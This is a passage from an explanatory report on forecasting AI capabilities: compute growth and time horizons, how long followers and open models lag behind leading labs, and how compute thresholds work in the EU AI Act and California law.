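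To check their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared the time horizons of different-sized models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, inferring the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks. If the model is right, the horizon should rise with compute along a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope in both families. It roughly did over four orders of magnitude, with tenfold more training compute multiplying the horizon by about 2.8. The line flattened somewhat at the top, even after they adjusted for the different ratios of text to parameters within each family.

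They then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, a model with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same horizon arrives seven years later than on the old trend. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins. If the flattening in their data is real, the delays are longer still, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

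The forecast's biggest assumption is that compute for experiments is the only input to research. With human researchers added as an input, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But the forecast explicitly excludes a future in which AI researchers speed up progress on a fixed supply of chips. If that happens, its dates will be too late.

The model assumes that the horizon has grown at a constant rate since 2019, but Wiblin notes that the doubling time fell from seven months to four after the middle of 2024. Anson Ho wrote in the Epoch AI newsletter of February 2026 that abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data probably explains the improvement. This is evidence that the horizon can grow for a year or so without much growth in training compute. It is weaker evidence about research compute as a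 whole, because OpenAI was spending much more on that.

### Who reaches an ability, and when

All these forecasts are about the best model in the world. For some purposes, such as preparing for misuse, it matters more when other developers will be able to train or download a model with the same ability.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of better chips and methods. The "access effect" is the fall in the cost of a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is the improvement a developer gets for a fixed budget. A leader with a large budget benefits from both, so smaller developers can match last year's best models while the leader develops new abilities.

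As an illustration, suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and the efficiency of both improves 3x a year while their compute grows 5x. The follower then reaches each new ability about 10 months after the leader. If both stop adding compute but efficiency still improves 3x a year, the delay grows to 2.1 years. A slowdown in compute growth would therefore give society more time between the first appearance of an ability and its spread, unless it also narrowed the gap in compute.

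Leaders can lose their advantage when performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute helps little there. Where AI systems compete directly, as in trading, a small lead may still be worth a great deal. Pilz and colleagues also point out that leaders tend to increase their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which widens the gap.

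In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) predict that the gap will close anyway. They argue that returns to compute diminish so strongly that even a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than its rivals' will eventually have little advantage. Their argument rests on scaling laws, in which loss falls towards a floor that no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. The leader's advantage in loss cannot exceed the follower's distance from that floor, which shrinks towards zero as the follower's compute grows.

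The same calculation with METR's time horizon gives the opposite result. If the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 for every tenfold increase in compute, a leader with 100 times the follower's compute has a horizon about eight times as long. When the follower can do one-hour tasks, the leader can do tasks of about eight hours. When the follower reaches ten hours, the leader reaches about eighty, so the lead has grown from about seven hours to about seventy while the ratio has stayed the same.

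A sequel, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), accepts that convergence depends on the measure, and extends the argument to the compute a model uses to answer. Test scores must converge, because no model can score more than 100%. The time horizon has no such limit, but using more compute per answer has so far extended it with sharply diminishing returns. So a richer company may not be able to keep its lead just by running its model for longer on each answer. Whether converging losses matter depends on whether people pay for slightly better predictions or for longer pieces of work.

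So far the best open models have stayed close behind the best closed ones. Their average lag in 2026 was four months on Epoch AI's general index, but Epoch found longer lags on some other tests, including about 7 months on visual reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026 and 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks in October. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from testers who run open models through outside services that degrade their performance.

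The AI Futures forecasters also doubt the four-month figure, because it would imply that a Chinese model was about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview by August 2026, which they think is false. A lag of six to eight months seems a better working assumption for demanding tasks. Defenders would have that long between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and the first model with the same ability that anyone can download and modify, if the closed model's developer notices the ability at once.

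### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Such a threshold is an implied forecast that models below it will not be dangerous enough to need the extra rules.

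The case for a compute threshold is largely practical. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, but can't test the model until it has been trained. The threshold also exempts small companies and universities, which cannot afford runs large enough to cross it. Pilz and colleagues add that if dangerous abilities appear first in the models of the largest investors in compute, overseeing those few companies covers the most severe risks, at least for a time.

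Hooker objects that the relationship between compute and ability changes too fast for a fixed compute threshold, and the evidence on efficiency supports her. DeepSeek-V3 took a third of the EU's threshold to train. GPT-4, which it roughly matches, took about twice the threshold by outside estimates. The EU's legal presumption of systemic risk therefore applies to GPT-4 but not to the newer DeepSeek-V3.

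Lawmakers could lower the AI Act's compute threshold each year to keep it at the same level of ability, but it would soon cover far too many models. If efficiency improves 3x a year, the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold the EU adopted in 2024 would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP by 2028, which is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. At 10x a year, it would have to fall to 10²¹ FLOP, about the most that the four chips used to train the Tiny Recursive Model could have done in the three days that training took.

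Growth in compute creates the opposite pressure. Epoch AI projects that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, will rise from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030. No single threshold can both isolate the leading models and catch every model above a fixed level of danger, because a regulator that raised it to examine only the leading models would miss more of the efficient ones that follow.

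Under the Act, the European Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Act's recitals count compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, so a developer can't avoid the threshold just by moving work out of pre-training. The recitals don't clearly cover the compute that another company used to train a teacher model.

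The EU's threshold is still in law. Its duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the Commission. The American executive order that used 10²⁶ FLOP has been revoked, but California adopted the same number in a 2025 law on frontier models. California reserves its strictest duties for developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. This keeps those duties on large companies even as runs of 10²⁶ FLOP get cheaper, but a small developer with an efficient and dangerous model would escape them.
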